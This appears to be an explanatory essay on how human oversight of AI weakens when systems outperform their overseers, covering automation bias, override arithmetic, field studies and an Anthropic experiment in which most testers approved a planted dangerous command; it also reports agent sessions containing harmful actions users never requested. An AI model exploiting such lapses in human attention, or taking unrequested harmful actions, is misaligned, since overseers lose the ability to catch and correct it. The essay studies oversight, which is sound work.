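# How human oversight weakens when AI systems become more expert and predictable than their overseers

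## What human oversight requires

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors a system, judges its output and can correct or stop it. Hospitals, banks, police forces and armies rely on it where a machine's mistake could hurt somebody. Oversight assumes that the person can tell when the machine is wrong and will then act. Engineers and psychologists were already arguing over this assumption in the 1980s, when the machines being overseen ran chemical plants and flew aircraft.

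A hospital might use an AI tool to look for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The tool marks suspicious regions, gives a probability of haemorrhage and drafts a report. A radiologist looks at the scan and the draft, then approves or changes the draft. No report reaches the emergency doctors without the radiologist's approval. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through much the same case. An override occurs when the radiologist replaces or blocks the tool's finding. An expertise gap is a difference between what an AI system and its overseer know or can do in a task. There is such a gap here if the tool picks up faint bleeds that the radiologist cannot see.

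### Watching, approving and setting limits

Oversight and control overlap, and writers distinguish them differently. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, separate them by timing and level. Control works before or during a system's use and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of managers and regulators, and works mainly through detection, repair and incentives. Gaube and colleagues use "oversight" in its usual, broader sense, which covers both monitoring and the power to intervene. The narrower usage still helps avoid confusing watching a system with being able to act on it. A clinical safety officer may see from the logs that an AI tool has got worse since a software update but have no authority to switch it off. Conversely, a software rule can stop the tool from reading children's scans without anyone monitoring it.

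The person's place in the process varies too. The radiologist who approves every report is "in the loop". If reports go straight out while a radiologist watches the stream and steps in when something looks odd, that radiologist is "on the loop". A committee might also restrict the tool to certain groups of patients without ever seeing an individual report. One hospital can use all of these at once. Gaube and colleagues recommend several layers, with one person correcting single reports, another looking for drift across many reports, and a compliance officer enforcing the rules.

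*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, ranks five roles for users of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver sees only the risky or failed steps. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) summarizes the observer's role as monitoring only. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" among the problems they leave open. A click doesn't show whether the user read what they approved. Approving every step is also not clearly better oversight than letting the agent run and stepping in when needed. An Anthropic study of its coding agent Claude Code found that experienced users stop approving each step but interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks, as Digital Watch reported in *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's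 Claude Code*. The interruptions show that users were watching the agent, though not whether they were right to interrupt.

### Authority on paper and influence in practice

The radiologist holds formal authority, the recognised right to make the final decision. Effective control, which economists model as "real authority", is actual influence over what the hospital decides, whoever holds that right. One way to measure the radiologist's effective control is to compare the reports the hospital issues with those it would issue if it approved every draft automatically.

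Suppose the tool drafts 1,000 reports and gets 30 wrong. The radiologist changes ten drafts, correcting errors in six and introducing errors into four that were right. The radiologist has the final say on all 1,000 reports, but the number of wrong reports falls only from 30 to 28. This may still count as complementarity, meaning that a human and an AI together do better than either alone, if the radiologist working alone would have made more than 28 errors. If the changes had corrected five drafts and spoiled five, the review would have had no net benefit for patients. This is nominal oversight, in which a person approves decisions but in practice almost never improves them.

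The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), calls oversight meaningful only if it improves the quality of decisions. As a cautionary example, it describes HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, used to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the score. According to the EDPS, people with the right to overrule a system may not do so because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge an output that draws on specialised data. The second reason stems from the expertise gap, and it applies whether or not the output is correct.

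### Accuracy and predictability

Average accuracy is the share of cases a system gets right, while predictability is how regularly it behaves as its users have come to expect. If two tools each misread 50 scans in 1,000, they are equally accurate, but one might fail only when the patient moved during the scan while the other could fail on any scan. A radiologist who knows the first tool's weakness can concentrate on the blurred images, but would have to check every scan read by the second. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives a similar example of six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an average performance of 62.5%. One system's failures vary with how winding the road is, another's vary with the fog, and for two of the systems it is unclear whether any pattern exists.

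In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure part of what makes a system predictable. They run each task several times, take the share of successful runs p, compute (2p − 1)² and average the result over all tasks. A system that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds nine times in ten on every task scores 0.64, although both have the same accuracy. A hospital therefore cannot judge a system's predictability from its accuracy alone. They also check whether a system's confidence matches its results, so that it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

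A tool that reads 995 of every 1,000 scans correctly is predictable in the everyday sense, because the radiologist expects it to be right and it nearly always is. But its five errors may still be impossible to foresee. This makes the tool hard to oversee, since the radiologist has good reason to trust it but no way to tell when not to.

A feeling of familiarity with a system is also a poor guide to how well someone can predict it. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked 200 people to predict the behaviour of a program that classifies the sentiment of texts. When the program was made more random, people's predictions got worse, but it did not seem any less predictable to them. Adding explanations changed how predictable the program seemed but did not change how accurate the predictions were.

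### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the overseer's purpose. They argue that an overseer needs four things to do this, and that the four together are enough: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

An overseer has causal power when they can change the system or its effects. Someone who can only watch lacks it, as does someone with what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, such as a broken stop button or an override that everyone downstream ignores by default. The EDPS points out that when the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group could not change how Ofqual applied it. With more autonomous systems, the overseer's power also depends on how the system behaves. A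 system shows deference when it lets people decide, correct it or switch it off even though it could act on its own judgement. An example is a tool that could send its reports straight to the ward but waits for the radiologist and accepts correction.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation. The radiologist has to know roughly what the tool is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. This knowledge need not be perfect, but an expertise gap reduces it. A hospital might try to compensate with a second AI system that points out likely errors in the first one's drafts. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for such methods, which let weaker judges supervise stronger AI systems.

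Self-control means being able to choose any of the available courses of action and carry it through. A radiologist at the end of a double shift may lack it. A rested person may also lack it if their work is so uneventful that their mind wanders. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles.

Fitting intentions are the wish to do the job properly. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could meet all the other conditions and still use the role to disadvantage applicants of colour. A more ordinary failure comes from productivity targets that reward overseers for accepting the machine's output quickly. Rules meant to strengthen the overseer's sense of duty can also backfire. If radiologists must justify each override in writing, some will leave a doubtful draft unchanged because they cannot explain their doubt.

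On a common philosophical account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also what make a person morally responsible for an outcome. Sterz and colleagues therefore summarize effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, if no human could have seen the bleed, the radiologist was not morally responsible for missing it, even if they signed the report. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These feelings don't settle who deserves blame, but they suggest that people notice when their role gives them no real influence.

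Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much knowledge or power is enough because, they argue, it differs from one setting to the next. That is reasonable, but it leaves a hard case unresolved. A hospital can give a radiologist a working override button, manageable shifts and pay that does not depend on speed. It is much less clear how the hospital could give the radiologist enough knowledge to judge a tool it bought because the tool detects more than radiologists do.

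### Bainbridge's impossible task

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already stated this problem in general form in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote about process plants and flight decks, where automation had left the operator with two jobs, watching the automatic controls and taking over when they failed.

She argued that if engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer will make it faster than the operator, weigh more factors and apply the criteria more exactly. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge in general terms whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not adequate for these decisions, the operator has no adequate standard for telling which ones are acceptable. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible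 task."

Suppose a radiologist oversees a tool that detects bleeds on scans, and the tool reports a small bleed that the radiologist doesn't see. Either the tool is wrong or the radiologist has missed a bleed. Looking at the scan again can't settle the question, because the hospital bought the tool to find bleeds that radiologists miss. Overriding the tool replaces the stronger reading with the weaker one, and approving its report adds no new information.

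Bainbridge did not think more equipment would solve the problem. A display could show operators the correct values for comparison, but a computer that can generate those values could also compare them, and then somebody has to monitor that computer. Alarms have the same problem, since someone must notice when they stop working. If people must check the details, she wrote, the computer has to make decisions using methods and at a speed they can follow, even where a more efficient method exists, which may mean accepting worse decisions.

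"Impossible" is too strong as a general verdict, though, because it assumes that the machine's judgement is better than the overseer's, and organisations adopt machines for other reasons too. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her point with the words "more reliably, or cheaper", and a hospital that bought its tool to save money may still employ radiologists who read better than the tool does. The radiologist may also know something the tool does not, for instance that the patient had surgery last week. And some errors, such as a report filed under the wrong name, take no special skill to spot. The argument is strongest where person and machine look at the same evidence and the person reads it less well.

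Later writers have distinguished four difficulties in the monitor's job: capacity, attention, attitude and keeping skills current. These have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the others.

Overseeing a machine can be an impossible task because human capacity is limited. A machine may handle more information than a person can, and faster, and a radiologist can't change that by trying harder. In high-speed financial trading, a faulty program can complete many more trades before a human works out what has gone wrong.

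The attention problem would remain even if the overseer were the better judge. According to vigilance research that Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. She adds that requiring operators to keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The attitude problem concerns what the overseer has come to believe about the machine. After months of good drafts, the radiologist may look at the scans less closely because the tool usually works, which is automation complacency. Or the radiologist may notice a suspicious shadow and sign the all-clear anyway. This is automation bias, the habit of following a system's output over other available evidence. Sterz and colleagues observe that it is rational to turn one's attention to other work when a system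 performs well, so the overseer need not be lazy.

Overseers need current skills, and skills fade without use. Bainbridge warned that an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one, and will have to take over just when something has gone wrong and the work calls for more skill than usual. She also worried about the next generation, because the first monitors relied on skills they had gained by running their plants by hand, and their successors would never acquire those skills. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

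## When overruling a more accurate machine makes decisions worse

When a radiologist and an AI tool disagree about a scan and a second look doesn't resolve the disagreement, the hospital still has to put one of the two answers in the report. The better choice depends on how often each is right.

Suppose the only question is whether the scan shows a bleed. The tool answers correctly with probability *a* and the radiologist with probability *h*, and their errors are independent. With only two possible answers, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The chance that only the tool is right is *a*(1 − *h*), and the chance that only the radiologist is right is *h*(1 − *a*). The second is larger only if *h* − *ah* > *a* − *ah*, which simplifies to *h* > *a*. So when they disagree, the radiologist is more likely than the tool to be right only if the radiologist is more accurate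 overall.

If a tool is right 95% of the time and a radiologist 85%, they disagree on average on 185 of 1,000 scans, and the tool is right in 142.5 of those. Always following the tool gives 950 correct reports. Overriding it at every disagreement gives 850, and tossing a coin to settle each disagreement gives 900. If the radiologist reconsiders each disagreement and picks the right side in a share *q* of them, the total is 807.5 + 185*q*, since both are right on 807.5 scans to begin with. That beats 950 only if *q* is above 77%. The table repeats the calculation for a weaker and a stronger tool, with the same radiologist.

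| Per 1,000 scans, radiologist right 85% of the time | Tool right 90% | Tool right 95% | Tool right 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 220 | 185 | 157 |
| Tool right | 135 | 142.5 | 148.5 |
| Radiologist right | 85 | 42.5 | 8.5 |
| Share of disagreements the radiologist must judge correctly to match the tool | 61% | 77% | 95% |

When the tool improves from 95% to 99% accuracy, disagreements become only slightly rarer, because most of them come from the radiologist's own errors. The job feels much the same, but the radiologist can now do only a fifth as much good by overriding the tool.

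A careful radiologist might follow the tool by default and override it only when something about the scan looks suspicious. An override helps if it is more likely right than wrong. When the two disagree, the odds start at 142.5 to 42.5 against the radiologist, or about 3.4 to 1, so the suspicious sign has to be more than 3.4 times as common when the tool is wrong as when it is right. With the 99% tool, it has to be more than 17 times as common.

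*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a similar workflow, in which a worker checks an AI's output and redoes the task after detecting an error. If the AI's accuracy is *a*, and the worker catches a share φ of its errors and redoes those tasks with accuracy *h*, the chance of a correct result is *a* + (1 − *a*)φ*h*. This can never fall below *a*, because the worker in the model redoes only work that is wrong. Real reviewers also doubt some work that is right. A radiologist who catches half of the 95% tool's errors and rereads those scans with 85% accuracy gains about 21 correct reports per 1,000. If the same radiologist also doubts 15% of the correct drafts and rereads those scans with the same accuracy, about 21 correct reports per 1,000 become wrong, which cancels the gain.

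Checking an AI's output also takes effort, and Huang and colleagues show that small differences in how well people can check may lead to sharp differences in what they do. In their model, one worker checks the output carefully, while another who is only slightly worse at spotting errors finds that checking is no longer worth the effort and passes everything on unread, even though neither is lazy or misjudges the AI.

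### When the reviewer has something to add

The comparison of *h* with *a* does not depend on the errors being independent. The tool reads 100 more scans correctly than the radiologist, so when they disagree, it is right 100 more times than the radiologist is. The overlap between their errors does affect how much there is to gain from overruling the tool. If the radiologist also misreads all 50 scans that the tool misreads, they disagree on 100 scans and the tool is right every time. If they never misread the same scan, they disagree on 200 and the radiologist is right on 50. A reviewer who makes different kinds of error from the machine could therefore do more good, but still has to work out when to overrule it.

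Knowing when the tool is less reliable would help with that. Suppose the tool is right about 99% of 900 clear scans and 59% of 100 blurred ones, again giving 950 correct reports. If the radiologist decides the blurred scans alone and still gets 85% of them right, the total rises to 976. The gain disappears if blurring leaves the radiologist no more accurate than the tool. A radiologist who gets only 60% of the blurred scans right adds one correct report.

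Private information works in a similar way. The tool's 95% accuracy is an average over all patients, and it may be much less accurate for patients when it doesn't know a relevant fact, such as that they had an operation last week.

If bleeds are rare, the value of overruling the tool also depends on which answer it gave. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients have a bleed, and both readers are as accurate on these patients as on the healthy ones. In 52.5 of the 185 disagreements, the tool alone reports a bleed, and it is right in only 14.25 of them. In the other 132.5, the radiologist alone reports a bleed, and the tool is right in 128.25. A radiologist who overrode the tool only when it alone reported a bleed would raise the number of correct readings from 950 to 974, though few hospitals would accept 14 more missed bleeds to avoid 38 false alarms.

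### What happens when people and AI decide together

Experiments have mostly confirmed the arithmetic. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together, and in over 95% of the combined systems a person made the final decision. On average, the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Adding the AI improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but adding people reduced it by 0.54 when the AI was better.

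Yet the combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. A hospital that compares its error rate before and after buying a tool may therefore see a real improvement and never check whether the tool would have done better by itself.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with its help 69%. If their errors were independent, people picked the correct answer in about 60% of their disagreements with the AI, but they needed to do so in about 69% to match its accuracy. When classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are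 also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

They also found that showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference. That is odd if knowing when the AI is unsure is so useful. A more recent experiment suggests this may be because an AI's stated confidence can be a poor guide to its errors.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, fact-finding, long documents and detecting deception. More than 420 people recruited online answered them, as did GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Xu and colleagues then combined the human and AI answers using rules such as "use the AI's answer unless its confidence falls below a threshold". On the 952 test questions, the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time, the AI's answer 68.9%, and the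 best rule's answer 69.3%. The study was far too small to distinguish this 0.4-point gain over the AI alone from no gain.

Overruling the AI could have helped on only 8.9% of the questions, where it was wrong and the human was right. That figure would have been about 15% if their errors had been independent, so people and the AI often got the same questions wrong. A perfect rule would still have gained nearly nine points, but the actual rules captured less than a twentieth of that. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and on the deception questions its confidence predicted whether it was right no better than chance. People had the most to offer on those same questions. They were slightly more accurate than the AI on one of the three deception datasets, and they noticed social manipulation where the AI noticed technical threats.

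Xu and colleagues also tested two ways to help people answer the questions the AI was least confident about. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions the AI had answered correctly, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. It rose by 5.3 points on questions the AI got wrong, which could be due to chance. People also tended to choose the first suggestion even when the second was correct. The assistance mainly led people to agree with the AI, which does little to improve oversight.

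The second method broke each question into about nine smaller ones. The AI answered these, asked people about any on which it was less than 80% confident, and assembled the final answer. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual searches, although each figure rests on 20 questions or fewer. It lowered accuracy by almost 42 points on graduate-level science. On the 17 deception questions, every final answer was wrong. The AI had divided the conversations by subject, creating subtasks about gardening advice, for example, but none about whether the other AI was behaving suspiciously, so people were never asked about that.

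The participants were not experts, and specialists might have done better on the science questions. The size of the accuracy gap between people and the AI also seems to matter. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier study of factual claims by Jain and colleagues (2025), in which people were right 80.6% of the time and the AI 87.7%. That gap was seven points, compared with 19 in Xu and colleagues' study, and people and AI combined were right 89.3% of the time, more than either alone. Lay reviewers probably have even less to add on questions like these when the model is stronger than GPT-5-mini.

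### Judges, child-welfare screeners and teachers

Professionals at work know things that online participants don't, so they ought to have a better chance of overruling a machine correctly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States, who decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. A fairly simple formula gave each defendant a risk score based on factors such as age, criminal record and current charges, and recommended release or detention. The judges could overrule it for any reason, and did so in 12% of cases where it recommended release and 54% of cases where it recommended detention.

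A judge may override the formula because they see the defendant differently or because they are more lenient in general. Angelova and colleagues separated the two by holding the release rate fixed. If a judge released 80% of defendants, for example, they compared how many of those missed a court date or were rearrested with how many would have done so had the formula chosen which 80% to release. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate it from the records of judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

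The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the formula when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so other legal aims could not justify the result.

The other 10% of judges did better than the formula, in both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made better use of facts outside the formula, since they overruled it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Every judge had such facts, but most would have done better to ignore them. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely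 to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

A judge may follow a formula's recommendation without believing it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. These results fit the idea that a recommendation protects judges from blame if the decision turns out badly.

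Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did considerably better than the bail judges. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. From August 2016, a tool used county records to give them a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault made some of its inputs wrong, often because the database returned zeros, so the screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and looked at what the screeners had done.

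The screeners had often noticed when a displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the true score was higher, and around 30% otherwise. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the under-scored group and for 15% of the rest. The screeners coped less well with scores that were too high. They needed a supervisor's approval to close a call that the tool had flagged for mandatory investigation. They sent 57% of the wrongly flagged calls for investigation, compared with 66% of all flagged calls.

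These results are consistent with the arithmetic because the tool was not the better forecaster in these cases. It was working from false records, while the screeners could see the true ones and had heard the call. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired afterwards would do as well, but they can't tell from their data, which end in December 2017.

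Experts may not fully correct a machine even when they have the right answer in front of them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a piece of student work that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. For some teachers it was 8, so the given mark was too harsh, and for others it was 2, so the given mark was too lenient. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI had.

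Teachers corrected an overly harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. Those who thought it came from a colleague ended up about 1.4 points from the fair mark on average. Those who thought it came from an AI ended up about 0.3 points (22%) further away, after adjustment for differences between the teachers. When the mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no detectable difference.

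Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness makes an AI look competent. Their evidence is weak, since teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's whether the mark was harsh or lenient. The stakes were also low, with one hypothetical student and a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey. Still, a label alone changed how well teachers performed oversight, even though there was hardly any expertise gap. The label would probably sway the same teachers at least as much if they had to find the error themselves.

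### Why a reviewer may never find out

Most experiments give reviewers no chance to learn from experience when to trust the machine. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. With such feedback, the human-AI combinations beat the better of the two alone by an average of 0.12 standard deviations, while without it they fell short by 0.17. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. No study varied only the feedback, so other differences between the experiments may explain the contrast. But the results make sense, because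 an explanation is more useful to someone who can find out whether it was right.

Feedback at work is often one-sided, though. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, model a doctor who decides whether to perform a biopsy on each of a series of patients, with a recommendation from a machine. Because the stakes are high, the doctor does what seems best for each patient and doesn't experiment to test the machine. The doctor starts with some belief that the machine is the better judge and revises it as results come in, but only patients who have a biopsy produce results. If the machine recommends a biopsy and the doctor decides against it, the doctor doesn't learn who was right.

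A doctor who can check diagnoses only by biopsy may misjudge whether they or the machine is more accurate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a tumour, the machine is right 95% of the time and the doctor 85%, and their errors are independent. If the doctor performs a biopsy on every patient the machine flags, the only disagreements they can check are the 52.5, on average, in which the machine flagged a tumour and the doctor did not suspect one. The machine is wrong in 38.25 of these, so the doctor would conclude that their own judgement is better. If they then perform biopsies only on the patients they suspect themselves, the disagreements they can check are the 132.5 in which only they suspected a tumour. The machine is right in 128.25 of these, so it now looks far better. Unless the doctor allows for the patients who had no biopsy, whichever policy they follow will look like the worse one.

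De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that in some conditions the doctor hesitates forever, regularly overruling the machine but never ignoring it altogether. In others, the doctor may become wrongly convinced that the machine is better. People who keep overruling a superior machine may therefore be drawing reasonable conclusions from the cases they see. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, stressed when it announced the result that such people are not necessarily prejudiced against machines.

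A bail judge is in a similar position. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so a judge who detains someone against the formula's advice never finds out whether that was a mistake. Angelova and colleagues needed three and a half years of court records to estimate how the judges as a group compared with the formula. Their estimates for individual judges were still mostly too imprecise to show reliably which ones belonged to the better 10%.

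## How reliable machines weaken attention and skill

Reviewers who seldom find out whether their overrides were right judge the machine mostly by the errors they happen to notice. Most people look less closely at a machine that rarely errs, which can start a loop. A radiologist whose AI tool makes few errors checks its drafts less carefully and notices fewer of the errors that remain. The tool then looks better than it is, so the radiologist trusts it more and reads fewer scans with full attention. After a few years without that practice, they may be unable to spot an error even when they try.

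The loop can begin without any loss of ability. The table shows a radiologist who at first catches 60% of a tool's errors, then relaxes and catches 20% after the hospital installs a better version. In the last row, a faulty update makes the new version as error-prone as the old one.

| Per 1,000 drafts | Wrong drafts | Errors caught | Errors missed | Error rate the radiologist sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
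| Old version, close checking | 50 | 30 | 20 | 3% |
| New version, light checking | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0.2% |
| New version after the faulty update, light checking | 50 | 10 | 40 | 1% |

The radiologist now does very little and sees an error rate of 0.2% when the real one is 1%. Relaxing seems harmless because the new version still leaves fewer errors in the reports than the old one did. After the faulty update, the radiologist misses 40 errors, twice as many as with the old version, but notices only a third as many, so they may not be alarmed.

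A smaller improvement could have left patients worse off straight away. If the new version made 40 errors and the radiologist caught 40% of them, 24 would reach the emergency doctors instead of 20.

### Why people miss rare errors

The half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited reflects what psychologists call the vigilance decrement: people detect less the longer they keep watch. People searching images also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This prevalence effect can affect even a rested radiologist at the start of a shift.

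Part of it is sound reasoning. As with overrides in general, the rarer the tool's errors, the stronger the evidence the radiologist needs before changing a draft. If a share *p* of drafts is wrong, and a needless change does as much harm as a missed error, a warning sign justifies a change only if it is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as common in wrong drafts as in right ones. That threshold is 19 when 5% of drafts are wrong and 199 when 0.5% are. If a missed error does 20 times as much harm, the thresholds fall to about 1 and 10, but the more accurate tool still requires evidence about ten times as strong. A radiologist who has adjusted to the more accurate tool will dismiss faint signs that they would once have acted on, and will usually be right to.

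But the radiologist has to estimate *p* from the errors they notice. In the second row of the table, the real error rate of 1% implies a threshold of 99, but the rate the radiologist sees implies 499. They would then demand about five times as much evidence as they should, and so notice even fewer errors.

### Complacency and automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both tendencies. They found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A radiologist who also has a pile of scans to read unaided will spend less time checking the automated drafts, because those are usually fine. Experts also become complacent, and practice alone does not overcome it.

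People watch a less reliable system more closely because they see it fail more often. Buying a worse tool to keep people attentive would still be a poor remedy. In the table, the old version left 20 errors in the reports despite close checking, while the new one would leave ten even if nobody checked it.

A complacent radiologist does not look closely enough, but automation bias can also affect one who does. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the weak form, which they regard as close to complacency and to negligence, people follow a machine without consulting contrary evidence within easy reach. In the strong form, people know of the evidence but treat the machine as a higher authority and follow it anyway. Either form can lead to an error of commission, such as acting on a false alarm,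 or an error of omission, such as doing nothing because no alarm sounded.

Jovchevski and colleagues recount a 1992 flight-simulator study of errors of commission, in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a simulated engine fire. Three quarters of them did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist, compared with a quarter of pilots who used a traditional checklist. These figures alone can't show whether the pilots overlooked the instruments or read them and believed the checklist. The distinction is clearer in a case from the 2003 Iraq war, when US Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Investigators found that the operators had followed the system's threat classification despite having seen that some of its displays were wrong.

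Experience does not consistently protect people against automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though the less experienced were more likely to follow the AI. But a 1998 study found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. A 2017 review found automation bias in medical tasks such as reading heart traces, even when people had nothing else to do.

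Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if the overseer had a reasonable chance to check the system's output. They discuss reports that Israeli analysts spent only seconds approving some of the targets proposed by Lavender, an AI system used in the Gaza war. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that, to the extent that the analysts lacked time to verify a target, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system. An organisation that blames such errors on its reviewers' psychology may be overlooking the workload it gave them.

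People can also trust a machine too little. Some avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it outperforms them. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. The same radiologist might trust a tool too much for months, then too little after one memorable error. Noticing an error can therefore break the loop, but the radiologist may then override a tool that is still more accurate than they are.

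### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported one of the largest tests of whether people pay attention to what they approve. Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it acts. In auto mode, an automated check reviews each action instead and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

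Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

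The testers would have added almost nothing to the automated check, because most of the commands they stopped were ones it also blocked. They stopped only six of the 116 commands it allowed, so the two together would have blocked 943 commands instead of 937. If the testers had been as likely to stop those 116 as any others, they would have stopped about 16 of them.

The testers were professionals and the commands were clearly dangerous, so inattention probably explains more of the misses than ignorance does. The decline over a session fits this explanation. But testers who had already answered 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest in other ways, such as working faster.

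In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which is not in itself a bad sign because most of the commands are safe. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The two figures measure different things, since a user may reject a safe plan because they want something else built. Still, they suggest that people will disagree with an agent when it asks about something they care about and can judge. A request to run one more command in the middle of a project gives them less to think about.

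Many users had stopped answering prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point used a mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that skips them. The question of whether attention fades over 50 prompts barely applies to these users.

The experiment has limits. The testers worked in a test environment on code that was not theirs, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own database was at risk. Each saw only one planted command. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little unless we know how often the actual check blocks safe commands. Anthropic was studying its own product, and it gains from a feature that lets its agents work longer without interruption. Its announcement says that auto mode users at companies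 that adopted it complete about 25% more code submissions.

Data from real projects also favor auto mode but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. These weaknesses make the size of auto mode's advantage uncertain, but they have much less effect on the case against manual approval. Even if people outside the experiment rejected dangerous commands three times as often, they would still approve most of them. Anthropic nevertheless advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

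### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

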